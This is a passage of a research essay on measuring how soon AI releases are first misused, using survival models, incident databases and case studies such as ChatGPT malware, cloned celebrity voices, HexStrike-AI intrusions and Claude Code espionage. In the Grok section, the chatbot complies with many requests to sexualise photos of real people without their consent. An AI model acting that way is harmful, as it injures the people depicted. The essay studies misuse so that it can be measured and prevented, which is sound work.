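With 10 events, f is 1.86, so an estimated mean of 6 months has an interval from about 3 to 11 months. With 150 events, f is 1.17 and the interval runs from about 5 to 7 months. Ten events could therefore be enough to distinguish a wait of months from one of years, but not to make fine comparisons between kinds of release. The true uncertainty is larger because releases differ. Combining data from several developers helps only as far as their models are similar, so it only partly answers this objection.

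Attackers may not need the newest model either. In all the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These older models may have been good enough. Fable's safeguards may also have kept attackers out, or its price may have deterred them, since Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it cost twice as much as Opus. We can't tell from these cases which reason mattered most.

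If the event requires a gain over older models, a release that attackers never need belongs to the never-event share, which is a valid result and useful to the developer. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most the attackers who can apply new knowledge but can't discover it themselves, which suggests that these are the attackers to watch. A group that can already do the work without AI may have little reason to switch to a new model.

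### Several waits in a row

Modeling only the total time from release to misuse leaves out the steps in between. A multi-state model includes them by following each release through a series of states, with a separate hazard for each transition. For AI misuse, the states could be release, access by potential misusers, adaptation of the model into a working tool, first misuse, and public report.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access takes an average of 1 month after release, adaptation another 2 months, and misuse a further 3. If each step has a constant hazard and they are independent, the probability of no misuse by month t is:

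S(t) = 0.5e^(−t) − 4e^(−t/2) + 4.5e^(−t/3)

In the multi-state model, the average wait from release to misuse is 6 months. An exponential model with the same average gives a 15 percent chance of misuse in the first month, but the multi-state model gives only 1.8 percent, because three steps have to happen first. By month 12, the multi-state model gives the higher chance, 93 percent compared with 86 percent. Its overall hazard starts at zero and rises, even though the hazard of each step is constant.

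Knowing how far a release has got also changes the forecast:

| What has happened so far | Chance of misuse in the next month |
|---|---|
| Potential misusers have no access | 1.8% |
| They have access but no working tool | 6.3% |
| Somebody has built a working tool | 28% |

Releases do not always pass through the states in order. The people who got into Mythos Preview had access without any public release, and an existing attack framework can make adaptation almost instantaneous. The suspension of Fable 5 returned ordinary users to the no-access state for 19 days. The survival model can include such a return for hosted systems, but not for open weights that people have already downloaded.

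*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model of the race over a software flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and create an exploit, while a defender has to find it and then build, test and ship a patch. Each action except shipping may fail and have to be repeated. If every uncertain action had a 50 percent chance of success per round, the attacker would be ready after 4 rounds on average, while the defender would need 7 to ship the patch, and users would still have to install it. Landolt and colleagues conclude that giving defenders a new model first can offset this disadvantage. A forecast of AI misuse could likewise track defenders' preparations alongside the steps towards misuse.

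The last step, from misuse to public report, needs its own hazard because the public often learns of misuse late. Bloomberg's report on Mythos Preview came 14 days after the unauthorised access began. Each additional state needs its own dated events, so ten releases can't support precise estimates for four steps. If nobody recorded when the first working tool appeared, the analyst has to merge adaptation with the step before or after it.

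## What records of AI misuse exist, and what do their dates mean?

To measure the lag, we need the date of a release and the date of its first misuse, but none of the main public records reliably includes both. The incident databases rely mostly on news stories, and the date in an entry can be that of the harm, a court filing or the publication of an article. AI companies can see which model a customer used and when, but they publish only selected cases. An analyst usually has to identify the model from the sources behind an entry, then look up its release date.

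### The public databases

The CVE register was one inspiration for the AI Incident Database, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). But a CVE entry describes a flaw, whether or not anyone exploits it, while an AI Incident Database entry describes harm that has allegedly occurred or nearly occurred. AI has no equivalent register of capabilities that somebody could misuse.

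The sizes below come from Mengesha and colleagues, except the one for AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. That figure is a May 2024 count from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

| Record | Who enters cases | What qualifies | Size | Main date | Model and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits, editors decide | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | Event, with fallbacks | Product or model when known |
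| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that sorts news stories | Harm (incidents) or plausible future harm (hazards) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | News report | Only if the news gives them |
| AIAAIC | Anyone submits, reviewers decide | Public incidents and controversies, including potential harm | 905 (May 2024) | Occurrence, sometimes only a month or year | System name and year of release |
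| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Software labels existing cases | As in the AI Incident Database | Follows that database | As in that database | As in that database |
| Company threat reports | Company investigators | Misuse that the company chooses to publish | No common count | Usually detection | Product or model family, seldom the version |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read. Editors then apply the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An incident qualifies if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The database records allegations without trying to establish whether they are true.

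Editors should date an incident by the event itself or, failing that, by when the harm first occurred. If they can't find either date, they may use the date of a court filing or the first report, and as a last resort an article's publication date. They can explain an unusual choice in a note but don't have to, so an analyst may not know which kind of date an entry contains.

The AI Incident Database's Reporting Lag chart shows the time from each incident's date to the publication of its first report, not the time from release to misuse. The chart can make reporting look faster than it was, because an incident dated by its first report has a lag of zero.

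Each entry has a field for the systems involved, where editors name the product or model if they know it. Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to research this for older entries. Even a completed field may contain only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models.

The OECD's monitor is larger because it collects cases automatically. Its supplier, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model then sorts the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the monitor can count one event twice if articles about it are published more than four days apart, and that it also includes general stories about a risk. They searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025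 and found 77 matches, which fell to three individual cases after they removed general stories and duplicates.

Duplicates matter less when dating the first misuse than when counting incidents, because only the earliest report is used. But a general warning could be mistaken for the first misuse if nobody reads the underlying article. The monitor also changed its method in November 2024, and OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate procedure for earlier entries, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date may only reflect the new method. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats the data as a measure of media coverage.

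AIAAIC comes closest to recording both when a system was released and when it was misused. When Agarwal and Nene compared its fields with those of the AI Incident Database, only AIAAIC had the year of release. But a year is too coarse for measuring the time between release and misuse. If a system came out in 2025 and somebody misused it in 2026, that time could be anywhere from 1 to 729 days.

The MIT tracker adds labels to cases from the AI Incident Database but no new dates. The labels cover the type of harm, whether a human or an AI caused it, and whether it was intentional (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The intent label helps separate misuse from accidents.

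### Company threat reports

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish reports about people who misuse AI, but the reports have no common format or schedule. Mengesha and colleagues cite three that Google published between January 2025 and May 2026, and three that OpenAI published between May 2024 and February 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five state-linked groups in February 2024.

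A company that runs a model can log each account, each request and the model that answered it. Its investigators could often use those logs to date the first misuse they know of to the minute. Their published reports are much vaguer. Anthropic's September 2026 report used model family names such as Sonnet for its hacking cases. That name dates from March 2024, so on its own it leaves time zero uncertain by more than two years. Google usually names Gemini, and OpenAI usually names ChatGPT. The joint account from Microsoft and OpenAI gave no model versions for the five groups.

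Records of AI misuse tend to give the date it was detected. The Claude Code espionage campaign, for example, is dated to mid-September, but the attackers may have started earlier. In such cases, the time from release to detection is an upper limit on the time from release to misuse.

If a company reports no misuse of a model, there may have been none, or its investigators may have missed it or decided not to disclose it. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer has no logs to search.

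Some other firms also have useful logs. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 sessions over fourteen months in which people used AI models for security work. The logs contain 4,187 different model identifiers, so they might show how soon hackers try a new model. They can't date a first misuse on their own, because they record prompts rather than harm and many of the users were running legitimate security tests.

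### When did the harm begin?

In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues separate the date harm began from the other dates in these records. They needed to know when each incident began so they could check whether companies had warned investors about that type of AI risk beforehand. They combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They could match 1,901 of these to US securities filings from before and after the incident.

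An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and its linked articles. It had to find the earliest date of the harm itself, such as the first exploitation of a system or the publication of a fake video, and quote the passage that gave the date. The coding rules excluded the dates of releases, demonstrations, first reports, lawsuits and the articles themselves. If a fraud scheme began before it used AI, the start date was that of the first dated harm involving AI. If an article gave only a phrase like "since at least" a certain month, the model marked the date as an upper limit on the start date.

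These rules work well for studying waiting times, with one exception. If a system has only harmful uses, such as an app that creates fake nude pictures of real people, its release date could count as the start of harm. The wait would then be zero by definition, so an analyst would need to find the first actual victim or leave the case out.

Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for the harm in 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents (48 percent) and in 1,036 of the 1,901 (54 percent). Where they had both dates, the database date came a median of 117 days after the harm started, and the middle half of these gaps ran from 5 to 485 days. Reporting delay explains only part of the gap, because the databases date incidents differently. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC mean to record the date of the event, while the OECD monitor records the date of a news report. Even so, using database dates could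 easily add four months to the estimated wait between release and misuse.

The start dates also vary in precision. The model coded each as a day, month or year, and the researchers moved month-only dates to the first of the month and year-only dates to 1 January. This made little difference to their results, but it could badly distort an estimate of the lag. Suppose an AI model came out on 1 March 2026 and the sources date its misuse only to 2026. Moving the misuse to 1 January gives a lag of minus 59 days. The actual lag was between 0 and 305 days, and a survival model can use that range directly.

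The 1,901 incidents are a poor guide to misuse. Malicious use accounts for 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901, partly because the smaller set leaves out companies that do not file with the US securities regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The larger set includes 3,828 cases of malicious use, but the records for 1,706 of them list no organisation that provided or deployed the AI.

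That leaves 2,122 cases. If start dates are as common among them as in the full set, about 1,000 have both a start date and a named organisation. Far fewer would be the first misuse of a particular release. The coding scheme also has no field for the model's version or release date, so researchers would have to go back to the articles to identify the release.

### A test against mandatory reports

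News-based records would be less of a problem if they tracked the underlying events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026) tests whether they do for self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The paper compares these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

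The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by two months raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result. Late reporting therefore explains little of the mismatch.

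The researchers also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The two sources agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance was achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so I would not rely on the third decimal place. The AI Incident Database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state every month.

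The database's editors never set out to record every minor collision. The comparison with California also uses monthly counts, so it can't show whether the databases date first cases better than they track volume. They may, because the first case of a new kind of misuse is more newsworthy than the fiftieth.

However, misuse is probably harder to record than collisions, because criminals try to hide it, while a crash on a public road has witnesses. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers do not disclose what they do and that failed attacks go unreported, and they could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. We know how badly news coverage tracked collisions only because California collected its own reports. No mandatory record of AI misuse in general exists to compare the databases with, so their error could be just as large and nobody could measure it.

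### The missing denominator

California also makes companies report how many miles their cars drive autonomously, so analysts can calculate incidents per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, although the fall was not statistically significant. Most AI systems have no comparable public figures on use, so a rise in misuse could mean that a model is more dangerous or that more people are using it.

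A survival model needs a list of the releases that nobody misused. Incident databases don't provide one because they record a release only when something goes wrong. Suppose a database lists ten releases that were first misused within a year, after an average of three months. If developers made 12 comparable releases in that period and analysts followed each for a year, 83 percent were misused within the year, but if developers made 100, the figure is 10 percent. The database would look the same in both cases, and its three-month average would describe only the releases that were misused.

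Studies of software flaws can avoid this problem by starting from the CVE register. An AI study would have to begin with a list of releases.

A spreadsheet of releases needs to show whether investigators looked for misuse of each one, and when they last did. Otherwise, a blank in the misuse column might mean that they looked and found none, or that nobody looked. Only the first gives a usable lower bound on the time from release to misuse, and that bound extends only to the date of the last search.

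### What a usable table would hold

A usable table would have one row for each combination of release and harm type. Here are four invented rows, with all dates in 2026:

| Release | Harm type | Public access | First misuse | First public report | Last search | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model A, version 2.0 | Fraud | 1 March | 15–31 March | 10 July | 30 November | 14 to 30 |
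| Hosted model A, version 2.0 | Network intrusion | 1 March | None found | None | 30 November | More than 274 |
| Open-weight model B, version 1.1 | Fraud | 5 May | By 20 August | 20 August | 30 November | 0 to 107 |
| Open-weight model B, version 1.1 | Network intrusion | 5 May | None found | None | 30 June | More than 56 |

The date of first misuse is a range because sources rarely give an exact day. Recording the report date separately shows how long misuse stayed out of public view. The search date shows how far an analyst can trust a row with no recorded misuse. The two intrusion rows differ mainly because investigators stopped looking at model B in June. The "more than" figures assume that the searches would have found any misuse, which is a strong assumption for an open-weight model.

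A full table would also need columns for other possible starting dates (such as limited access or the release of weights), any suspension or withdrawal, the source for each date, and whether the evidence identifies the exact version or only a product.

### What reporting rules would add

Some new laws could supply better dates, though mostly to governments. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that asks for the incident's start date, end date and date of detection, and the product's software version. An analyst could use the version and start date to calculate the lag between release and incident. But the Commission does not formally define these dates or say how precise they must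 be. As a possible remedy, Sidhu and colleagues discuss having reporters state whether each date is known, estimated or unknown.

The EU rules cover only "high-risk" AI systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and much ordinary fraud would not meet their definition of a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

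California's law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from 2027. Neither law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI.

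Wider reporting would catch more of the ordinary cases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. The OECD has developed a common reporting framework, which its *AI Incidents* presents as a way to make records comparable across countries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework includes a category for intentional misuse. Companies have so far reported few incidents voluntarily, at least in securities filings, where Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

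All of these rules and proposals concern incidents, so even full compliance would not produce a list of releases without misuse. Listing all releases is fairly easy because developers announce most of them. It takes more work to search every month for misuse of each model, including the models that seem harmless.

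## How long were the lags that have been observed?

People abused a voice-cloning tool within six days of its launch, and they abused Grok's image editing within four days of a new button appearing on X. The recorded lags for hacking range from about one month to about ten. Most of these figures are upper limits, so the true lags may have been much shorter.

The table covers ten cases of misuse from six releases, plus two harms with no confirmed case. ElevenLabs sells AI-generated voices. HexStrike-AI is a free framework that lets AI models operate more than 150 security tools. Where nobody has published the date misuse began, the range for the lag starts at zero, because misuse could have begun on the day of release.

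| Release and time zero | Harm | When misuse happened | Lag in days | First public report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Malicious code | By 29 Dec 2022 | 0–29 | 6 Jan 2023 | Analysts checked the code; no known victim |
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Software for an illegal market | By 31 Dec 2022 | 0–31 | 6 Jan 2023 | Code on a forum; no known market |
| ElevenLabs voice cloning, 23 Jan 2023 | Hate speech in celebrities' voices | By 29 Jan 2023 | 0–6 | 30 Jan 2023 | Company confirmed misuse, but not these clips |
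| Claude Code, 24 Feb 2025 | Extortion | By Aug 2025 | 0–188 | Aug 2025 | Developer's investigation |
| Claude Code, 24 Feb 2025 | Espionage | By mid-Sept 2025 | 0–203 | Nov 2025 | Developer's investigation |
| HexStrike-AI, 10 July 2025 | Network intrusion (forum claims) | 26–27 Aug 2025 | 47–48 | By 3 Sept 2025 | Weak; no confirmed attack |
| HexStrike-AI, 10 July 2025 | Network intrusion (one attacker's toolkit) | Dec 2025 | 144–174 | By March 2026 | Second-hand; month only |
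| HexStrike-AI, 10 July 2025 | Network intrusion (Japanese firm targeted) | By 11 May 2026 | 0–305 | 11 May 2026 | Google's investigators |
| Grok "Edit Image" button, 24 Dec 2025 | Sexualised images of real people | By 28 Dec 2025 | 0–4 | 1 Jan 2026 | Public images; time zero open to dispute |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Illicit distillation | By 31 Aug 2026 | 0–83 | Sept 2026 | Developer's investigation; exact model inferred |
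| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Network intrusion | None found by 31 Aug 2026 | More than 83 | None | Developer's search |
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Mass-casualty biological attack | None confirmed by 5 Dec 2026 | More than 1,466 | None | No public case |

### Days: cloned voices and edited photos

ElevenLabs (2023) announced the public test version of its platform, which included voice cloning, on Monday 23 January 2023. The following Sunday, users of the forum 4chan posted clips in which voices that sounded like celebrities made racist and other abusive remarks. Vice reported on the clips, and the next day ElevenLabs said it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) dates this statement to 30 January.

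ElevenLabs confirmed the misuse without saying which clips it meant. Vice inferred that the clips came from ElevenLabs's tool because a 4chan post contained many of them and a link to the test version. AFP found that many posts mentioned the company and that some users claimed it had banned them. This evidence is fairly strong, but the six-day lag is less certain. It would be longer if measured from when a group of early testers got access, before 23 January, and shorter if somebody misused the tool earlier in launch week. ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who made it, so it could probably determine the date of first misuse from its logs.

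The company also reacted quickly. By 1 February it had announced that free users would no longer be able to create custom voices, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). This change probably lowered the hazard, so anyone studying later misuse of the tool would have to account for it.

There is far more evidence for the Grok case, but it is harder to date. A new button let any user alter any picture on X by typing an instruction, and the person who had posted the picture could not opt out. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a complaint about the button from 24 December 2025, the day before Elon Musk promoted the button. According to the news site Zeale, a post from Grok's account on 1 January dated one abusive image to 28 December.

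A chatbot's account of its own past is unreliable, but other evidence points to the same week. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. That figure doesn't prove abuse by itself, since some of the people may have been fictional or may have consented. By Friday 2 January, nine days after the first complaint about the button, India had given X 72 hours to take down unlawful content (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

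The button may be the wrong time zero, though. The images that researchers counted came from Grok's public account, which users could ask to alter a photo by replying to it. People were already abusing that route months earlier. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported on 6 May 2025 that Grok answered requests to remove a woman's clothes with pictures of her in a bikini or lingerie. Chan writes that the problem snowballed in late December, when Grok "apparently began granting a large number of user requests". If so, the change was partly in how often Grok complied, and developers rarely announce such changes.

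The lag was at most four days, counting from the button's release. Including the May 2025 images would make it minus 232 days, because they predate the button. A consistent count for those images would start when users could first tag Grok in a public reply. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* dates that feature to 2025, so the lag to Maiberg's report was at most 125 days. The December surge was therefore at best the first known misuse of the button, and a later wave of misuse of Grok's image editing as a whole.

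Restrictions reduced the misuse but did not end it. Conger and colleagues reported that X limited image creation to paying users and, the following week, said that nobody could prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January.

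*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) then sampled Grok's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. Grok made an image in roughly 50,000 of these conversations, and in about 3 percent of those it sexualised a real person without consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. Sexualising someone without consent is a narrower category than showing them in minimal clothing, so the drop from 53 to 3 percent does not measure how well the restrictions worked.

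### Weeks: malicious code from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *OPWNAI* (2023), by Check Point Research, the research arm of a security firm, describes how people on criminal forums used it over the next month. On 29 December, one forum user shared a program that searches a computer for common types of file and sends copies to a server. He said he was using ChatGPT to recreate known malware. Check Point's analysts confirmed that the program was a basic tool for stealing files.

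An earlier post, from 21 December, may also qualify. In it, a forum member called USDoD shared an encryption script that he said was the first he had ever written. With some repairs, it could have become ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But the script also had harmless uses, and USDoD credited "OpenAI", which had released other models before ChatGPT. The 29 December post names ChatGPT and explicitly describes malware, so 29 days is the safer upper limit.

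On 31 December, someone posted an explanation of how to use ChatGPT to build a market for illegal goods, along with code that looks up cryptocurrency prices for the payment system. The post shows intent, but nobody has shown that it led to a working market.

All these dates are when people posted their code, which they must have written earlier. Sergey Shykevich, a manager at Check Point Research, told SC Media that he had not expected to see malicious tools "within two to three weeks".

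Check Point did not identify a victim. Writing malware with the model and giving it to other criminals still counts as misuse under the definition used here, because the person used the model for a harmful purpose. A study that counts only attacks would have to treat ChatGPT's lag as continuing past December.

### Months: HexStrike-AI

On 26 August 2025, the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that manages traffic into company networks. Check Point reported that over the next 12 hours, people on underground forums discussed using HexStrike-AI to find and attack vulnerable systems. One poster claimed success, and some people offered to sell lists of apparently vulnerable machines. Check Point wrote that attackers were trying to use HexStrike-AI "within hours of its release".

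HexStrike-AI was more than six weeks old by then. Ecosyste.ms' *hexstrike-ai* (2025), an entry in an open-source software index, lists 10 July as the day the developer created the public repository, and the index had processed the code by the early hours of 11 July. Check Point may have meant a later version, but as of January 2026 the repository had no tagged releases from which to date one. The "hours" therefore seem to measure the lag from Citrix's disclosure of the flaw to the forum talk, rather than the lag from the AI tool's release.

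The claim of an attack is also weak. Attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the three flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so malicious files on NetScaler machines don't show that anyone used HexStrike-AI. People on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate, especially if they have something to sell. TechRadar cautioned in *New AI-powered HexStrike tool is being used* that the chatter was not enough evidence of abuse.

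The OECD automated monitor's entry *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) has an AI-generated summary that overstates the evidence by referring to "real-world security breaches". An analyst who relied on it would record a confirmed attack after 47 or 48 days. The forum posts are still some evidence of misuse. If the lists for sale were genuine, somebody had used the tool to look for victims, which is misuse even without a break-in.

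Better evidence came later, in a feature by the British company Assured (2026). It reports that the intruder behind a series of break-ins at FortiGate firewalls was using HexStrike-AI in December 2025 and moved to a custom system called ARXON within eight weeks. The December use gives a lag of 144 to 174 days, though the feature does not date the first attack with HexStrike-AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) then reported that a suspected Chinese state-linked actor had deployed HexStrike-AI against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. This is the strongest evidence that anyone used the tool against real organisations, because Google's own investigators analysed the activity. They described it only as recent, so we know only that it happened by 11 May 2026, 305 days after the tool's release.

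The lag for HexStrike-AI is 47 or 48 days if a forum claim is enough, about five months if a second-hand account is enough, and up to ten months if the analyst requires a first-hand investigation. A stricter standard of proof can lengthen the lag but not shorten it. Two analysts who agree on every fact could still disagree about the speed of misuse because their standards differ, so a study should set its standard of proof in advance, along with its definitions of time zero and the event.

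Two more lags, measured from the release of Claude Code, appear to be months long. Anthropic reported an extortion campaign in August 2025, at most 188 days after the release, and detected the espionage campaign in mid-September, at most 203 days after it. By September the tool ran on newer models than at launch, so some of the delay may have passed before it had the necessary capability.

### Do people misuse media tools sooner?

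The upper limits on the lags are 4 and 6 days for the image and voice cases, and between 29 and 305 days for the cases involving hacking or malicious code. This suggests that the lags were longer in the second group, but the table can't prove it because eight of the ten ranges start at zero. The first extortion with Claude Code, for example, could have come as quickly as the first abuse of Grok's button. The only hacking lags with a lower limit above zero come from HexStrike-AI, and they depend on forum claims or a second-hand report.

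A real difference is still plausible, because media misuse can involve fewer steps than an intrusion. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading a fake sexual image used to take four steps: getting a suitable tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the image in private, and distributing it elsewhere. On X, a single public reply to Grok could do all of this. An intruder with a new AI tool still has to choose a target, get into its network and find something worth stealing. If each step takes time, more steps mean a longer lag, as in a multi-state model.

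The comparison also depends on which events we choose. A fake image harms its target as soon as somebody shares it, but ChatGPT's 29 days end when a malicious program appeared on a forum, and such a program harms nobody until somebody runs it against a victim. A fairer comparison with the Grok images would be the first time somebody broke into a company with ChatGPT's help, and Check Point's report doesn't identify any such case.

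Media misuse is also easier to notice than hacking. The public learned of the ElevenLabs clips one day after they appeared, and of the Grok image within about four days. The espionage campaign became public about two months after Anthropic detected it. People who post fake images usually want an audience, while intruders try to stay hidden, so an early intrusion can easily go unrecorded and a later one become the first documented case. The difference in lag between media misuse and hacking in the table is therefore probably larger than the true difference, but nobody has the data to estimate by how much.

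### Cases with no usable start or end date

Some important cases are missing from the table because no lag can be calculated for them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The analysts inferred this from the code, which contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. They did not think the criminals had used Google's Gemini, and they identified no other model, so there is no release date to use as time zero. The lag could be a few weeks if the criminals used the newest system, or more than a year if they used an old one.

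The same report names the exact model used by PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends the layout of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and carries out the model's instructions. Reports are rarely this precise, and knowing the exact model makes time zero easy to find. But an analyst would also need the date of the first infection, and malware can circulate for a long time before a researcher finds it.

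Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek, through a framework called Hermes Agent, to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. The attacker had also configured several other Chinese models and tested Claude Code. Even with a date for the first attack, an analyst would have to decide whether it ended the lag for DeepSeek, for Hermes Agent or for both.

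Losing such cases probably makes misuse look faster than it is. Journalists mention the launch date when somebody abuses a product launched last week, because the speed is part of the story, but a report about the abuse of a two-year-old model may not name the model. Long lags are therefore more likely to go unmeasured, although some short ones must be missing too.

### Why six releases don't make a survival curve

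The table gives upper limits of 4, 6, 29, 48, 83 and 188 days for the time from each release to its first misuse, if the forum claim about HexStrike-AI counts. A Kaplan-Meier curve drawn from these limits has a median of 29 days and reaches zero at day 188. Replacing the forum claim with the December case leaves the median unchanged, which might make the result look reliable.

This estimate is not reliable, because the table, like the incident databases, leaves out releases that nobody misused. Suppose developers also released 30 comparable products that nobody misused in the first 188 days. The survival curve would end at 30/36, or 83 percent, which is too high to give a median. With only 3 such products, it would end at 33 percent and the median would be 83 days. Nobody has counted the comparable products, so the data are consistent with either curve.

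The six releases are also very different: a chatbot, a voice service, a coding tool, a hacking framework, a button on a social network and a frontier model. Their events range from a forum post to an espionage campaign. Even with a complete list of releases, a single curve for all of them would not describe any planned product. Adding the remaining rows would not help much, since several come from the same release.

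Two of the cases had lags of less than a week, and one well-dated case is enough to refute a claim that misuse always takes months. A developer who launches a public image or voice tool therefore can't count on having a month to add safeguards afterwards. We can't tell from these cases how often misuse comes that quickly.

### Harms with no confirmed case

No mass-casualty biological attack enabled by AI appears on the public record as of early December 2026. The lag from ChatGPT's release is therefore more than 1,466 days, or about four years. This observation is right-censored, so recording it as "safe" or leaving it out would be a mistake.

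We can calculate how little such a wait rules out. If the hazard is a constant λ per year, the probability of seeing no attack in T years is exp(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest hazard that is still compatible with the quiet period at the usual 95 percent level:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For four years without an attack, the upper limit on the hazard is 0.75 per year, which would mean a 53 percent chance of an attack within the next year. The true hazard is probably far lower, because biological attacks on that scale were extremely rare before AI, and they require materials and laboratory work as well as advice. This judgement comes from knowledge about biological attacks, and the four years without one add only a little evidence for it.

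The record is even less informative about new models. For a model released six months ago, the upper limit is 6 events per year, so the average wait could be as short as two months. The years since ChatGPT's launch add little evidence about new models, because most of that time passed with weaker ones. An attack might also take a long time to prepare, so misuse could begin long before any visible event.

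Anthropic's search for biological misuse showed that evidence from before an attack is also hard to interpret. If an attack happened, the casualties would be obvious, but investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used AI or whether it had made a difference.

Mass exploitation with an AI-developed zero-day came much closer to happening. The criminals that Google Threat Intelligence Group described had a working AI-developed exploit for a popular system administration tool and planned to use it widely. It let them get past two-factor authentication, though they still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the developer to disclose the flaw, and believes that its discovery may have prevented the attack. As of that report, mass use of the exploit was unconfirmed.

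## How do hidden, late and prevented cases distort the estimate?

The recorded lags for AI misuse are based on approximate dates and leave out unreported and prevented misuse. Some of these errors and omissions make misuse look slower than it is, others make it look faster, and they may not cancel out.

### Dates known only to within a range

The wait from release to misuse for the Claude Code espionage campaign is interval-censored, because a report that attackers were active "by mid-September" only places it between 0 and 203 days.

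Analysts usually fit a survival model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that gives the observed data the highest probability. A wait known to lie between L and R days contributes this term:

P(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R)

If waits are exponential with a mean of 180 days, the range from 0 to 203 days contributes 1 − 0.324 = 0.676. If investigators had shown that the campaign began no earlier than 1 August (day 158), the term would be 0.416 − 0.324 = 0.092. A wide range has a high probability under many different curves, so it provides little evidence for one over another. An unfinished wait fits the same formula, with R at infinity and S(R) = 0.

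Many analysts assign each misuse a single date when they know only the range in which it happened. In an invented example, investigators check ten releases once, six months after launch, and find that people have misused seven and not the other three. The likelihood is (1 − S(6))⁷ × S(6)³, which is highest when S(6) = 0.3. Under an exponential curve, that gives a mean wait of 5.0 months. Dating all seven misuses to the day of the check gives 8.6 months, and using the midpoint of each range gives 5.6.

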